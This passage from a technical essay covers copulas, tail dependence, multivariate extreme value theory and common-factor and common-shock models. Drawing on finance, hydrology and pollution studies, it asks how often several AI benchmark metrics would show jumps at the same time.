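The maximal λ is still zero for the Gaussian copula when ρ is positive. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that equal thresholds already give the highest joint probability in that case. Koike and colleagues found that the same holds for the t copula in the limit, so the ordinary λ equals the maximal λ for both families. The refinement matters when dependence is asymmetric, for instance if most jumps in a coding metric came from general advances while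 a mathematics metric also had many jumps of its own.

### Fitting a copula to data

Analysts commonly start by converting the residuals to percentiles by rank, as in the table of six releases, so that a wrong guess about the marginal distributions cannot distort the copula. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Copula Modeling* (2007) works through this procedure on a small invented data set before applying it to hydrological records.

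Next comes the parameter. A quick method is to calculate τ and convert it, as above. The main alternative is pseudo-likelihood, which uses the copula's density c(u, v), a measure of how heavily the copula concentrates probability around each pair of percentiles. The analyst chooses the parameter θ that maximises the sum, over all n releases, of

ln c(uᵢ, vᵢ; θ)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the percentiles of release i. Statisticians call this a pseudo-likelihood because it treats the estimated percentiles as if they were the true ones. That seems to cost little: Frahm and colleagues report that, in their simulations, estimating the marginal distributions and the copula separately was about as accurate as estimating them together.

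The analyst repeats this for each family and compares the maximised sums, usually with a penalty for extra parameters, since a t copula has two and a Gumbel copula only one. The analyst can then simulate many samples from the best-scoring copula and check whether the real data resemble them. All of this assumes that the releases are independent draws, but successive models from one developer often share data and methods, so they contain less information than the same number of independent releases.

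Every release counts in the sum, and most releases are ordinary, so the middle of the data largely determines the parameter. The family's formula then extends the fit into the tail. A fitted Gaussian copula has a λ of zero whatever the data contain, and a Gumbel copula fitted through a τ of 1/3 always gives 0.41. According to Frahm and colleagues, a parametric estimate is efficient if the family is right but biased if it is wrong, while an estimate that assumes no family avoids that bias but varies more from sample to sample. One compromise is to fit the copula only to releases where both metrics are high, but this discards most of a short record. Zhang, Zhang and Cui (2017) warn in *Random Threshold Driven Tail Dependence Measures with Application to Precipitation Data Analysis* that a direct estimate of λ can be well above zero when the true value is zero.

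Even 1,250 observations may be too few to choose the right family. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette simulated 1,000 pairs of series of that length from a t distribution and tested whether a Gaussian copula could explain them. The test nearly always detected the difference when the t distribution had 4 degrees of freedom, but often missed it with 20. Missing it is harmless at a correlation of 0.5, where λ is about 0.015. Above a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, however, λ exceeds 0.1, so the test could accept a Gaussian copula that leaves out a real tendency for extremes to coincide.

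Malevergne and Sornette then tested ten years of daily exchange rates, with about 2,500 observations for each of 15 currency pairs. Depending on how they measured the misfit, 40% or 60% of the pairs were compatible with a Gaussian copula. For the German mark and the Swiss franc in the second half of the period, three of the four measures gave no reason to reject it, but the one most sensitive to the tails led to a decisive rejection. They suspected that a single outlier caused this rejection. If one day among 1,250 can change the result, a formal test on a few dozen AI releases will give an analyst very little information about the tail. The analyst would then have to choose a copula family mainly by judging what causes the jumps.

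### More than two metrics

Sklar's theorem holds for any number of variables, but the simple families become restrictive as variables are added. A standard four-variable Gumbel, Clayton or Frank copula has a single parameter, so every pair of metrics must have the same dependence. With two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, the dependence between the two mathematics scores would have to equal the dependence between a mathematics score and a coding score. A Gaussian copula allows a separate correlation for each of the six pairs but sets λ to zero for all of them. The t copula adds one parameter, ν, shared by all pairs.

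Three variables can also lack a joint Gaussian copula even when every pair has one, although Malevergne and Sornette state otherwise. Let x and y be independent standard normal variables. Let a third variable, z, have the absolute value of another independent standard normal variable, with a negative sign when x and y have the same sign and a positive sign otherwise. Any two of the three are then independent, but all three can never be high together. If the sign rule is reversed, all three exceed their 95th percentiles together twice as often as independent variables would. An analyst who checked only pairs would see no difference between these cases.

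Vine copulas offer more flexibility by building a joint distribution from two-variable copulas, some of which describe a pair after allowing for other variables. For three metrics, one version is

c(u₁, u₂, u₃) = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂)

The first factor links metrics 1 and 2, and the second links metrics 2 and 3. The third links metrics 1 and 3 after allowing for metric 2. Its inputs are conditional percentiles. For example, u₁|₂ is the percentile of metric 1 among releases with the same value of metric 2. Each factor can come from a different family, so one pair can have strong upper tail dependence while another has none.

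Four metrics need six pair copulas in three layers. The first layer has three ordinary pairs, the second has two pairs conditional on one other metric, and the third has one pair conditional on the other two. The conditional percentiles come from the copulas already fitted, so errors in the first layer carry through to later ones. Analysts usually assume that the dependence within a conditional pair stays the same whatever value the other metrics take. That assumption could fail in the extremes, for instance if mathematics and coding scores became more closely linked whenever a general index jumped.

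There are 24 ways to arrange four variables in a vine. If each of the six pairs can use any of the six copulas in the comparison table, the analyst has more than a million possible vine models to choose from before estimating any parameters. Thousands of daily market returns can narrow that choice, but Epoch's 13 record-setting models are too few, so a flexible vine fitted to them would mostly reproduce chance patterns in the sample.

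### The Gaussian copula in the credit crisis

The best-known failure of a copula involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds or loans and sell claims on the income in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the most senior one loses money only if many borrowers default. The senior tranche's safety therefore depends on how often borrowers default together. Estimating this is the same kind of problem as estimating how often several AI metrics jump together.

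MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, trace the history of the method that banks adopted. Between 1987 and 1991 Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, modelled a pool of loans whose borrowers' assets rose and fell together according to a multivariate normal distribution. He had almost no data on the correlations and chose the most familiar structure. David Li, who had trained as an actuary and worked in banking, later brought in copulas from research on annuities for married couples. One spouse's death can raise the other's risk of dying, and researchers had found that allowing for this lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li treated a company's default like a death, inferred each company's distribution of time until default from market prices, and joined these distributions with a copula.

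In the common one-factor version, each company's asset value is

Zᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

where Z is a factor that affects every company, εᵢ affects only company i, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. A company defaults when its asset value falls below a threshold. The formula is easy to understand and quick to compute, and a single correlation ρ covers every pair of companies. By the end of 2004, the three main credit rating agencies had all built the model into their tools.

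In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) predicted that the Gaussian copula formula would be remembered as instrumental in the losses of the 2007 and 2008 banking crisis, and wrote that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. The statistical criticism is that its λ is zero, so the model underestimates how often defaults cluster. If two companies each have a 2% chance of defaulting and τ between their default times is 1/3, the chance that one defaults given that the other does is 17% under the Gaussian copula, 30% under a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom and 51% under the Clayton copula, which concentrates dependence in the lower tail, where early defaults lie.

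Donnelly and Embrechts accept that the model was too simple and handled clusters of defaults badly, but they reject the claims that mathematics caused the crisis and that nobody saw the flaw. Embrechts had pointed out the zero tail dependence in a talk in New York in March 1999, and during the coffee break Li told him that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. Another warning came in May 2005, when the rating agencies downgraded Ford and General Motors. Investors who had used the model to hedge one tranche with another lost money on both, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the model's limits on its front page.

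Calibration was a second problem. Traders chose ρ to make the model match a tranche's market price, so a mispriced tranche gave the wrong ρ. Every tranche of a CDO depends on the same pool, so one correlation should have fitted all their prices. Instead, each tranche needed its own, and sometimes no correlation worked. Donnelly and Embrechts also blame poor modelling of the housing market, where many people believed that prices could only rise, and a system that let banks pass on the risk of the loans they made. A copula with better tail dependence would not have corrected default probabilities that were too low. But Donnelly and Embrechts argue that many companies would have avoided the top-rated tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

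Embrechts was defending his own field, but interviews support the claim that practitioners knew about the weaknesses. In a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears draw on 114 interviews. Five of the modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave a view on the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, and the fifth, who came closest to defending it, admitted that it lacked fat tails.

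They kept using it partly because everyone else did. A shared model let banks agree on prices. A trader whose model differed too much from the bank accountants' model might not get immediate credit for a deal's expected profit, which affected bonuses, and one who departed from the risk controllers' model could appear to be taking unhedged risks. Better alternatives appeared in the second half of the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that had switched to the alternative they describe.

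These replies refute the claim that a formula brought down the banks, but they do not justify the choice of copula. Vasicek picked the normal distribution because it was familiar, and its users kept it because it was convenient, so the assumption about the tail was not based on evidence about joint defaults. Banks continued to use Gaussian copulas after the crisis. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*, a later blog post, quotes a finding by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Of the banks that used copulas to model operational risk, such as losses from fraud and system failures, 83% used a Gaussian one.

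## Multivariate extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a mathematical reason for preferring one kind of tail to another, whereas the banks that used the Gaussian copula chose its tail out of familiarity and convenience. Under mild conditions, the largest values of a variable follow one of a few known patterns, so an analyst can fit a pattern to moderately large values and extend it past the largest value on record. Extrapolation always needs some assumption like this. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that flexible models such as neural networks assume almost nothing about how the data arise, so they behave arbitrarily where they have no data. AI weather models, for example, do worse than physical models on record-breaking events.

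### One series

One way to study the extremes of a series is to divide the record into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. As the blocks get longer, the distribution of these block maxima, after rescaling, approaches the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

Block maxima waste data, because a year with three very large values contributes only one of them. The alternative is to keep every exceedance of a high threshold u. If a value exceeds u, the chance that it also exceeds a higher level x is approximately

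(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The parameter σ sets the scale of the exceedances, and γ is the same shape parameter as for block maxima. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

The shape parameter γ determines how quickly larger values become rarer. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and enormous values remain possible. If γ is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and if γ is negative, the variable has an upper limit. The table uses the invented metric from the first section, where 5% of residuals exceed 5 points, and sets σ to 2 points.

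| γ | Chance of a residual above 10 points | Chance of a residual above 15 points | Level that one release in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 9.6 points |
| 0 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 3,000 | 12.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 420 | 19.9 points |

Just above the threshold, the three cases are almost identical. A residual that exceeds 5 points has a 58%, 61% or 63% chance of also exceeding 6. An analyst therefore needs many exceedances to estimate γ, even though it strongly affects probabilities further into the tail.

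Daily stock market losses have a heavy tail. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) studies 15,605 daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1961 to 2022. Its first estimate from the 500 largest losses corresponds to a γ of about 0.35, which means a loss twice as large is about seven times rarer. A benchmark score can't behave like this near its maximum, because it can't exceed 100%.

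### The largest values of several series

The largest residual each year on a mathematics benchmark and the largest on a coding benchmark are called componentwise maxima. They can come from different releases, so two high maxima in the same year don't necessarily mean that one release jumped on both benchmarks. But as the maxima are taken over longer periods, their joint distribution approaches a limiting form that also describes how often a single release is extreme on both.

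Each marginal distribution in this limit is a generalized extreme value distribution, and the copula belongs to a class called extreme value copulas. For two metrics, every member of the class has the form

C(u, v) = exp(ln(uv) × A(ln v / ln(uv)))

A is Pickands' dependence function. It is convex, and for any t between 0 and 1, A(t) is at least the larger of t and 1 − t and at most 1. The metrics are independent if A equals 1 everywhere, and are always at the same percentile as each other if A equals its lower bound everywhere.

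When both percentiles equal t, the copula reduces to t raised to the power 2A(1/2). The limit that gave the Gumbel copula's λ in the previous section then gives a general rule, which appears in *Extreme-Value Copulas* (2009):

λ = 2 − 2A(1/2)

The Gumbel copula is itself an extreme value copula. With θ = 1.5, its A(1/2) is 0.794, so λ is 0.41.

λ depends on only one point of the curve. The Marshall-Olkin copula with parameters 0.35 and 0.7, which appeared in the previous section, has an A(1/2) of 0.825 and a λ of 0.35. A Gumbel copula can have the same λ, but its A is lowest at t = 1/2, whereas the Marshall-Olkin curve falls further, to 0.767, at t = 1/3. That lower point reflects the stronger dependence that appears when the two metrics have different thresholds.

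### Which variables are large together

The spectral measure describes which variables are large together. To construct it, the analyst first replaces each residual's percentile p (from 0 to 1) with 1/(1 − p), so a residual at the 99th percentile becomes 100 and one at the 99.9th becomes 1,000. The analyst then calculates each metric's share of the release's total. A release at the 99th percentile on both mathematics and coding has values of 100 and 100, so each share is 50%. If it is at the 99th percentile on mathematics but only at the median on coding, the values are 100 and 2, and mathematics has 98% of the total.

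The spectral measure is the distribution of these shares among releases with very large totals. With two metrics, extremes tend to coincide if the shares are near 50% and to occur separately if they are near 0 or 100%. λ is twice the average of the smaller share.

Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, applied this method to 729 weekly returns of JP Morgan, Citibank and the technology company IBM, treating losses as the high values. For each pair, they kept the roughly 36 weeks in which the total was in its top 5%. For the two banks, each bank's share of the total was spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100%, and an exactly even spread would give a λ of 0.5. For JP Morgan and IBM, the shares were concentrated near the two ends, so the worst weeks for one were usually not among the worst for the other.

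With four metrics, each release has four shares. If mathematics and science usually jump together while coding and general knowledge stay near trend, the first two will have most of the total in many extreme releases. If all four jump together, the shares will be more equal. The limiting chance that all four metrics are extreme, given that a particular one is, equals four times the average smallest share. Pairwise λs do not generally determine this number, as de Carvalho and Ramos note in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012). But if any pair has a λ of zero, the limiting chance for all four is also zero.

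The theory assumes that the mix of shares stays the same as the total grows, so an analyst can estimate the mix from moderately extreme releases and apply it to more extreme ones. If all four metrics exceed their 95th percentiles in 1% of releases, they should all exceed their 99th percentiles in 0.2%, because each metric exceeds its 99th percentile one-fifth as often as its 95th.

No finite set of parameters can describe every possible form of this dependence. Any distribution of shares is allowed as long as every metric has the same average share, which is a half for two metrics and a quarter for four. *Bi-Free Extreme Values* (2018) contrasts this with the case of a single variable, whose limiting distribution needs only a few parameters. Analysts often choose a convenient formula, such as the logistic model, which has the same dependence as the Gumbel copula. The theory justifies using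 an extreme value copula for asymptotically dependent metrics, but it doesn't determine which one.

### A Pareto distribution for several variables

Threshold methods need a definition of an exceedance for several variables, and there is no standard one. Rootzén, Segers and Wadsworth (2017), in *Multivariate generalized Pareto distributions*, count an observation if at least one variable exceeds its own threshold. This includes releases where only one metric jumps, which provide evidence about how often one metric jumps without the others. Requiring every metric to jump would discard that evidence.

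As the thresholds rise, the distribution of these observations approaches a multivariate generalized Pareto distribution. Rootzén, Segers and Wadsworth show that anyone can simulate one as follows:

1. Draw a set of gaps, which are the distances by which each metric trails the leading one. The leader's own gap is zero.
2. Draw the leader's height above its threshold from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, independently of the gaps.
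3. Subtract each metric's gap from that height, then convert the result to the metric's own scale using its σ and γ.

Suppose the four gaps are 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 3. All four metrics exceed their thresholds only if the leader's height is more than 3, which has probability e^(−3), or about 5%. If the largest gap were 1, the probability would be 37%. Gaps vary between releases, so the chance that all four metrics exceed their thresholds, given that at least one does, is the average of e^(−largest gap). To get the overall chance that all four do, the analyst must multiply this average by the chance that at least one does, because the Pareto distribution describes only the exceedances, not how often they happen.

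The gaps can follow almost any distribution, so this version of the theory has no finite set of parameters either. Rootzén, Segers and Wadsworth (2016), in *Multivariate peaks over thresholds models*, noted that analysts had used such models in only a few applications, mostly with two variables.

### When joint extremes fade away

The methods so far work well only if the extremes keep coinciding at ever higher thresholds. If the metrics are asymptotically independent, A equals 1 everywhere and every share in the limit is 0 or 100%. In the limiting model, the metrics are then completely independent, even when they are strongly dependent at every threshold that matters in practice. The opposite mistake, assuming asymptotic dependence where there is none, overstates the risk, as in the North Sea design example.

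Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, addressed the problem with a new parameter, η, the coefficient of tail dependence. If each metric has a 1 in t chance of jumping, the chance that both jump is

t^(−1/η) × L(t)

where L is a slowly varying function, meaning that multiplying t by a constant barely changes L(t) when t is large. Under asymptotic dependence, η is 1 and L approaches a positive constant. Values between 1/2 and 1 mean that joint jumps are more common than under independence but fade away in the limit. An η of 1/2 means near independence, and a lower value means that jumps in one metric make jumps in the other less likely.

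For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, η is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.5 gives an η of 0.75, so 1/η is 4/3. If a jump in each variable becomes ten times rarer, a joint jump becomes 10^(4/3), or about 21.5, times rarer, compared with 10 times under asymptotic dependence and 100 times under independence. This calculation ignores L. With L included, a joint jump becomes about 24 times rarer from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile.

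The next table extrapolates further for the same pair, to estimate how often both variables exceed their 99.9th percentiles. Both exceed their 95th percentiles in 1.22% of cases.

| Method | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Assume asymptotic dependence | 1 in 4,100 |
| Use η = 0.75 and ignore L | 1 in 15,000 |
| Exact normal calculation | 1 in 18,000 |
| Assume independence | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Using η gives an estimate about 20% too high, while assuming asymptotic dependence gives one more than four times too high. Assuming independence makes the event look more than 50 times rarer than it is. The method also works for larger groups of variables. For four normal variables with pairwise correlations of 0.5, η is 0.625, so making each single jump ten times rarer makes the joint jump about 40 times rarer.

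To estimate η, the analyst converts each percentile p to 1/(1 − p), as for the spectral measure, and keeps the smaller of each release's two values. The smaller value exceeds a threshold only when both do. Its upper tail approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter η, so the methods for a single series apply. According to de Carvalho and Ramos, this approach understates the uncertainty because it ignores errors in the percentiles.

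Coles, Heffernan and Tawn (1999), in *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses*, recommend reporting both λ, which specialists in extremes usually write as χ, and χ̄, which equals 2η − 1. For normal variables, χ̄ is the correlation. If χ̄ is 1 and χ is positive, the variables are asymptotically dependent and χ measures how strongly. If χ̄ is below 1, χ is zero and χ̄ measures the strength of the dependence that remains at finite thresholds. Even together, χ and χ̄ do not give the probability of a joint jump. *Clustering of multivariate tail dependence using conditional methods* (2025) points out that estimating that probability requires a full probability model.

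It is often hard to tell which case applies. *Tail dependence coefficients*, from the documentation for the statistical software OpenTURNS, suggests assuming that χ is zero if its confidence interval includes zero at high percentiles. This rule is risky for a short record, where the interval may include zero only because it is so wide. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł tested for asymptotic dependence directly, using 729 weeks of data. They could not reject it for JP Morgan and Citibank at any threshold, and they rejected it for JP Morgan and IBM at every threshold. For Citibank and IBM, the result changed with the threshold.

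### What the others do when one is extreme

Ledford and Tawn's method applies only when every variable is large. An analyst might also want to know how far coding scores usually rise when mathematics scores jump, even if coding does not reach its own threshold. Heffernan and Tawn (2004), in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, modelled how the other variables behave when one is extreme. Their model covers both asymptotic dependence and asymptotic independence.

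They convert each variable to a scale on which the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles are about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. If one variable has a high value y on this scale, a positively associated variable has the value

αy + y^β × Z

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other variable follows the extreme one, and β controls how the scatter changes as y grows. Z is the remaining random variation, which does not depend on y. If α is 1 and β is 0, the distance between the variables stays about the same however extreme y becomes, so they are asymptotically dependent. If α is less than 1, the other variable falls further below y as y grows, so they are asymptotically independent. For normal variables with positive correlation ρ, α is ρ² and β is 1/2.

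Heffernan and Tawn estimate α and β from the observations in which one variable is high (days in their data, releases here), and they use the observed values of Z instead of assuming a formula for its distribution. To estimate the chance of a joint jump, an analyst simulates a jump in mathematics, takes the other metrics' Z values from one past release, and calculates the resulting values of those metrics. Repeating this many times gives the share of mathematics jumps in which all the other metrics jump too. Multiplying that share by the chance of a mathematics jump gives the joint probability.

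Their example uses five air pollutants measured in central Leeds, England, from 1994 to 1998. In the winter data, asymptotic dependence looked plausible for only two pairs, nitric oxide with nitrogen dioxide and nitric oxide with particulate matter. A model that assumed it for every pair would therefore have been wrong for most of them.

The model has several weaknesses for estimating joint jumps:

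- **Slow convergence.** Suppose that two normal variables have a correlation of 0.5 and one is at its 99.9th percentile. The limiting values of α and β put the median of the other at about the 84th percentile, but its true median is at the 94th. Heffernan and Tawn reply that they estimate the parameters from data instead of using the limits, so what matters is whether the fit is stable over the range of interest.
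- **Inconsistent answers.** The analyst fits a separate model for each metric that might be extreme. The chance of a joint jump calculated from mathematics jumps can differ from the chance calculated from coding jumps, although both describe the same event. Heffernan and Tawn recommend comparing or averaging the answers. In their simulations, forcing the parameters to agree made the estimates substantially worse.
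- **Errors in the joint tail.** *Extremal Characteristics of Conditional Models* (2022) shows that the model can imply the wrong η. It concentrates on the average and spread of the other variable when one is extreme. Under asymptotic independence, though, a joint jump happens only when the other variable is unusually high even by that standard.

Later versions often use the Laplace scale, which treats positive and negative dependence symmetrically. As *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes* (2015) explains, α then runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that high values of one variable tend to accompany low values of the other. Conditioning on several extreme variables at once is harder, and *Markov Kernels and the Conditional Extreme Value Model* (2012) states that it is unclear how to do so.

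### Models for many metrics

Going from four metrics to 20 raises the number of pairs from six to 190. Spatial models can handle hundreds or thousands of locations because they assume that dependence weakens with distance, but benchmarks have no obvious equivalent of distance. *Geometric extremal graphical models and coefficients of extremal dependence on block graphs* (Papastathopoulos and Wadsworth, 2026) reports that extreme value models for data without a spatial structure usually cover fewer than ten variables.

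Graphical models simplify the problem by leaving out direct links between some pairs. If mathematics and coding scores are linked only through general ability, an analyst who knows a release's score on a general index learns nothing more about its coding score from its mathematics score. The two scores are then conditionally independent given the index, and the graph has no link between them. A tree-shaped graph, which has no loops, needs only 19 links for 20 metrics.

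Conditional independence was difficult to apply to extremes. Papastathopoulos and Strokorb proved in 2016 that, in the usual models of componentwise maxima with a smooth density, two variables can be conditionally independent given a third only if they are unconditionally independent. *Graphical models for multivariate extremes* (2024) describes a different problem with threshold exceedances. At least one metric must exceed its threshold, so learning that one metric did not exceed its threshold changes which values the others can take.

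Engelke and Hitz (2018), in *Graphical Models for Extremes*, solved this by defining conditional independence separately for the cases in which a given variable exceeds its threshold. This let them build a large model from small groups of linked variables. Their main example is the Hüsler–Reiss distribution, whose role for extremes is similar to the normal distribution's role for ordinary data. It has one parameter, Γ, for each pair of variables, ranging from zero for complete dependence to infinity for independence. When the graph is a tree, the Γ for any two variables is the sum of the Γs along the path between them. If mathematics and coding are linked only through a general index, and each has a Γ of 1 with it, then each has a λ of 0.62 with the index, and the two have a Γ of 2 and a λ of 0.48 with each other.

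Engelke and Hitz applied the method to floods in the upper Danube basin, where the river network suggests a natural tree. They also show how to estimate a tree from the data when none is known. But their method assumes that all the variables are asymptotically dependent. Papastathopoulos and Wadsworth call this requirement particularly stringent when there are many variables. For AI metrics, it would mean assuming that joint jumps don't fade away at higher thresholds, which is much of what we want to find out.

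Researchers have tried to remove this restriction in work from 2025 and 2026. *Extremes of structural causal models* (2025) describes a broader definition of conditional independence that allows asymptotic independence. In January 2026, Papastathopoulos and Wadsworth wrote that this definition had not yet led to usable statistical methods. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin were more positive in May, listing it among the ways to build sparse models of asymptotically independent data.

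Papastathopoulos and Wadsworth use a geometric approach instead. They put each metric on an exponential scale, plot n releases and divide every coordinate by the logarithm of n. As n grows, the cloud of points fills a fixed shape, which shows which combinations of extremes can occur. For two independent metrics, the shape is a triangle whose edge crosses the diagonal at (0.5, 0.5). For normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the edge crosses at (0.75, 0.75), and under asymptotic dependence the shape reaches (1, 1). In all three cases, the coordinate at the crossing is η. The shape can represent both asymptotic dependence and asymptotic independence, and with more metrics it can show which groups of them can be extreme together.

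Combining these shapes with graphs gives simple rules for some models. On a tree, for example, the α between two distant metrics is the product of the αs along the path between them, so two links with an α of 0.25 give about 0.06. These results are mainly theoretical, but estimation methods are developing quickly. *A Geometric Framework for the Bayesian Estimation of Joint Environmental Extremes* (October 2026) applies Bayesian estimation to the geometric approach. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin review neural networks that learn the shape from data. Both methods still require extreme observations, and flexible networks generally need more of them.

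### What the theory assumes

The standard theory assumes many independent repetitions of the same process, but extremes often come in clusters, which reduces the independent evidence. In the S&P 500 data, Kiriliouk and Zhou estimated that extreme losses came in clusters of about five days on average. They tried to remove the clustering by keeping a large movement only if it was more than twenty days from any larger one already kept. This cut the data to 1,155 observations, but significant clustering remained. Modelling the changes in volatility and analysing the residuals worked better. Successive AI models from one developer may cluster similarly.

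The process must also be stable for past extremes to be a guide to future ones. In Leeds, high ozone levels accompanied high nitrogen dioxide levels in early summer but not in winter, when the sunlight that drives the reactions between them is weaker. Heffernan and Tawn analysed the seasons separately because a model fitted to the whole year would have described neither season well.

Finally, the threshold must be high enough for the limiting formulas to be accurate. Analysts usually check this by fitting the model at several thresholds and looking for a range where the estimates barely change. That requires many exceedances above each threshold, far more than Epoch's series of 13 models could provide.

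## Shared causes: common factors, common shocks and regime changes

Copulas and extreme value models describe how often extremes coincide, but not why. When a record contains too few joint jumps to choose between these models, an analyst can instead assume a cause that acts on several metrics and calculate how often it would make them jump together.

### One factor behind every metric

The simplest model of this kind is the linear factor model:

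Xᵢ = βᵢ × Y + εᵢ

The residual Xᵢ of metric i depends on a factor Y that affects every metric, such as how far a model's general ability lies above trend, and on noise εᵢ that affects only that metric. The loading βᵢ measures how strongly metric i responds to Y. The one-factor model of company defaults in the credit crisis had this form, with a normal factor and normal noise.

If the factor and noise terms are all normal, the residuals are jointly normal and λ is zero. Suppose the factor supplies half of each metric's variance. A release four standard deviations above trend on one metric usually has both a high factor value and high noise on that metric. A second metric shares the factor but not the noise, so the release is on average only two standard deviations above trend there.

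In a power-law tail, by contrast, a value twice as large is about 2^ν times rarer, where the exponent ν is the inverse of the shape parameter γ. An enormous residual then nearly always comes from a single enormous component, because two moderately large components at once are much rarer. The other metrics jump too if that component is the factor, but not if it is noise.

Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, turned this into a formula. When the factor and the noise have the same exponent, the λ between metric i and the factor is

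λᵢ = 1 / (1 + (σᵢ / (βᵢ × σ))^ν)

where σᵢ is the scale of the metric's noise and σ is the scale of the factor.

| Scale of the noise relative to the factor's contribution | λ if ν = 3 | λ if ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.11 | 0.06 |

If the noise has a heavier tail than the factor, it dominates the extremes and λ is 0; if it has a lighter tail, λ is 1. In a companion paper, *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* (2002), Malevergne and Sornette show that the λ between two variables with a common factor is the smaller of their λs with that factor. The same reasoning applies to four metrics. Suppose the tail exponent is 3 and the noise is half as large as the factor's contribution on the first two metrics, equal to it on the third and double on the fourth. If a particular metric is extreme, the limiting probability that all four are extreme is 0.11,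 however closely the first three follow the factor.

Malevergne and Sornette also state that λ is zero for every factor whose tail falls faster than a power law, including an exponential one. This is true for a normal factor but not for an exponential one. If the factor is exponential, the noise is normal with the same standard deviation and the loadings are 1, λ is 0.62 between a metric and the factor and 0.48 between two metrics. The average amount by which an exponential factor exceeds a high level stays the same as the level rises, whereas for a normal factor it shrinks, so joint jumps can persist at high thresholds even without a power law.

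A shared cause can also multiply the residuals instead of adding to them, like the shared divisor in the Student t copula. Such a cause produces joint extremes even between negatively correlated variables. A new training method that raises every score without making slumps more common is closer to an additive factor.

### A check against stock market losses

Malevergne and Sornette tested their formula on 20 large American stocks, using the S&P 500 index as the factor. They had 9,694 daily returns from July 1962 to December 2000. Each stock made up less than 1% of the index, so it had little direct effect on the factor. They estimated each stock's loading by regression and found that most tail exponents lay between 3 and 4. For losses, most of their λs were between 0.15 and 0.35 before 1980 and between 0.10 and 0.25 afterwards.

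For each period, Malevergne and Sornette then took the ten days with the largest falls in the index and counted how many were also among each stock's ten worst days. The count was incompatible with the estimated λ for two of the 20 stocks before 1980 and for four afterwards. They call these results very encouraging, though they note a systematic bias.

That bias is large. Across the 20 stocks, the estimated λs imply about 45 coincidences before 1980 and 40 afterwards, but the actual numbers were 23 and 68. A test based on ten days per stock can easily miss errors of this size. Malevergne and Sornette suggest that the calm markets of the earlier period produced too few truly extreme days for the limiting formula to apply. They attribute the later excess partly to 19 October 1987, when 12 of the 20 stocks had their worst day. Without those 12 coincidences, the later total is still 56, well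 above the implied 40.

The method is useful because it estimates λ from the loadings and the scale of the tails, which draw on far more data than the few joint extremes. But it assumes that extreme events affect each variable in the same proportions as ordinary ones, and the crash of 1987 suggests otherwise. Similarly, a major new training method might raise AI metrics more uniformly than the small improvements used to estimate the loadings.

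Newer models apply the factor structure only to the extremes. *Structured linear factor models for tail dependence* (2025) allows several heavy-tailed factors and noise with lighter tails. It proves that the tail dependence between pairs of variables determines both the number of factors and the loadings if some variables depend on one factor alone. A pure coding benchmark might be such a variable for a coding factor. *Dimension Reduction in Multivariate Extremes via Latent Linear Factor Models* (2026) likewise traces the extremes of many variables to a few unobserved factors. These models avoid the assumption that failed in 1987, but they need enough extremes to estimate the dependence between pairs.

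### Shocks that hit several metrics at once

Some shared causes are separate events rather than factors that take a value at every release. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, studied a machine with two components and three independent kinds of shock. One kind destroys only the first component, another only the second, and a common shock destroys both. They give the example of a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it.

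Let U, V and W be the waiting times until the first shock of each kind, with average rates a, b and c. Each component lasts until the first shock that reaches it, so the lifetimes are

X = min(U, W) and Y = min(V, W)

The first component survives past time s and the second past time t only if no shock of the first kind arrives by s, none of the second kind arrives by t, and no common shock arrives by the later of the two times. The probability of this is

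exp(−as − bt − c × max(s, t))

Both components fail at the same moment with probability c/(a + b + c), the common shock's share of all shocks. Under a Gaussian or Gumbel copula, simultaneous failure has probability zero.

For AI metrics, jumps take the place of failures. Suppose that, on average, each of four metrics jumps twice a year from its own causes, and a shock that makes all four jump arrives once every two years. Each metric then averages 2.5 jumps a year, 20% of them joint. The next jump among the four metrics has a 0.5/8.5, or about 6%, chance of being joint.

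The parameters of the Marshall-Olkin copula are these shares. In the earlier example, parameters of 0.35 and 0.7 mean that common shocks cause 35% of the first metric's jumps and 70% of the second's. The ordinary λ is the smaller share, 0.35.

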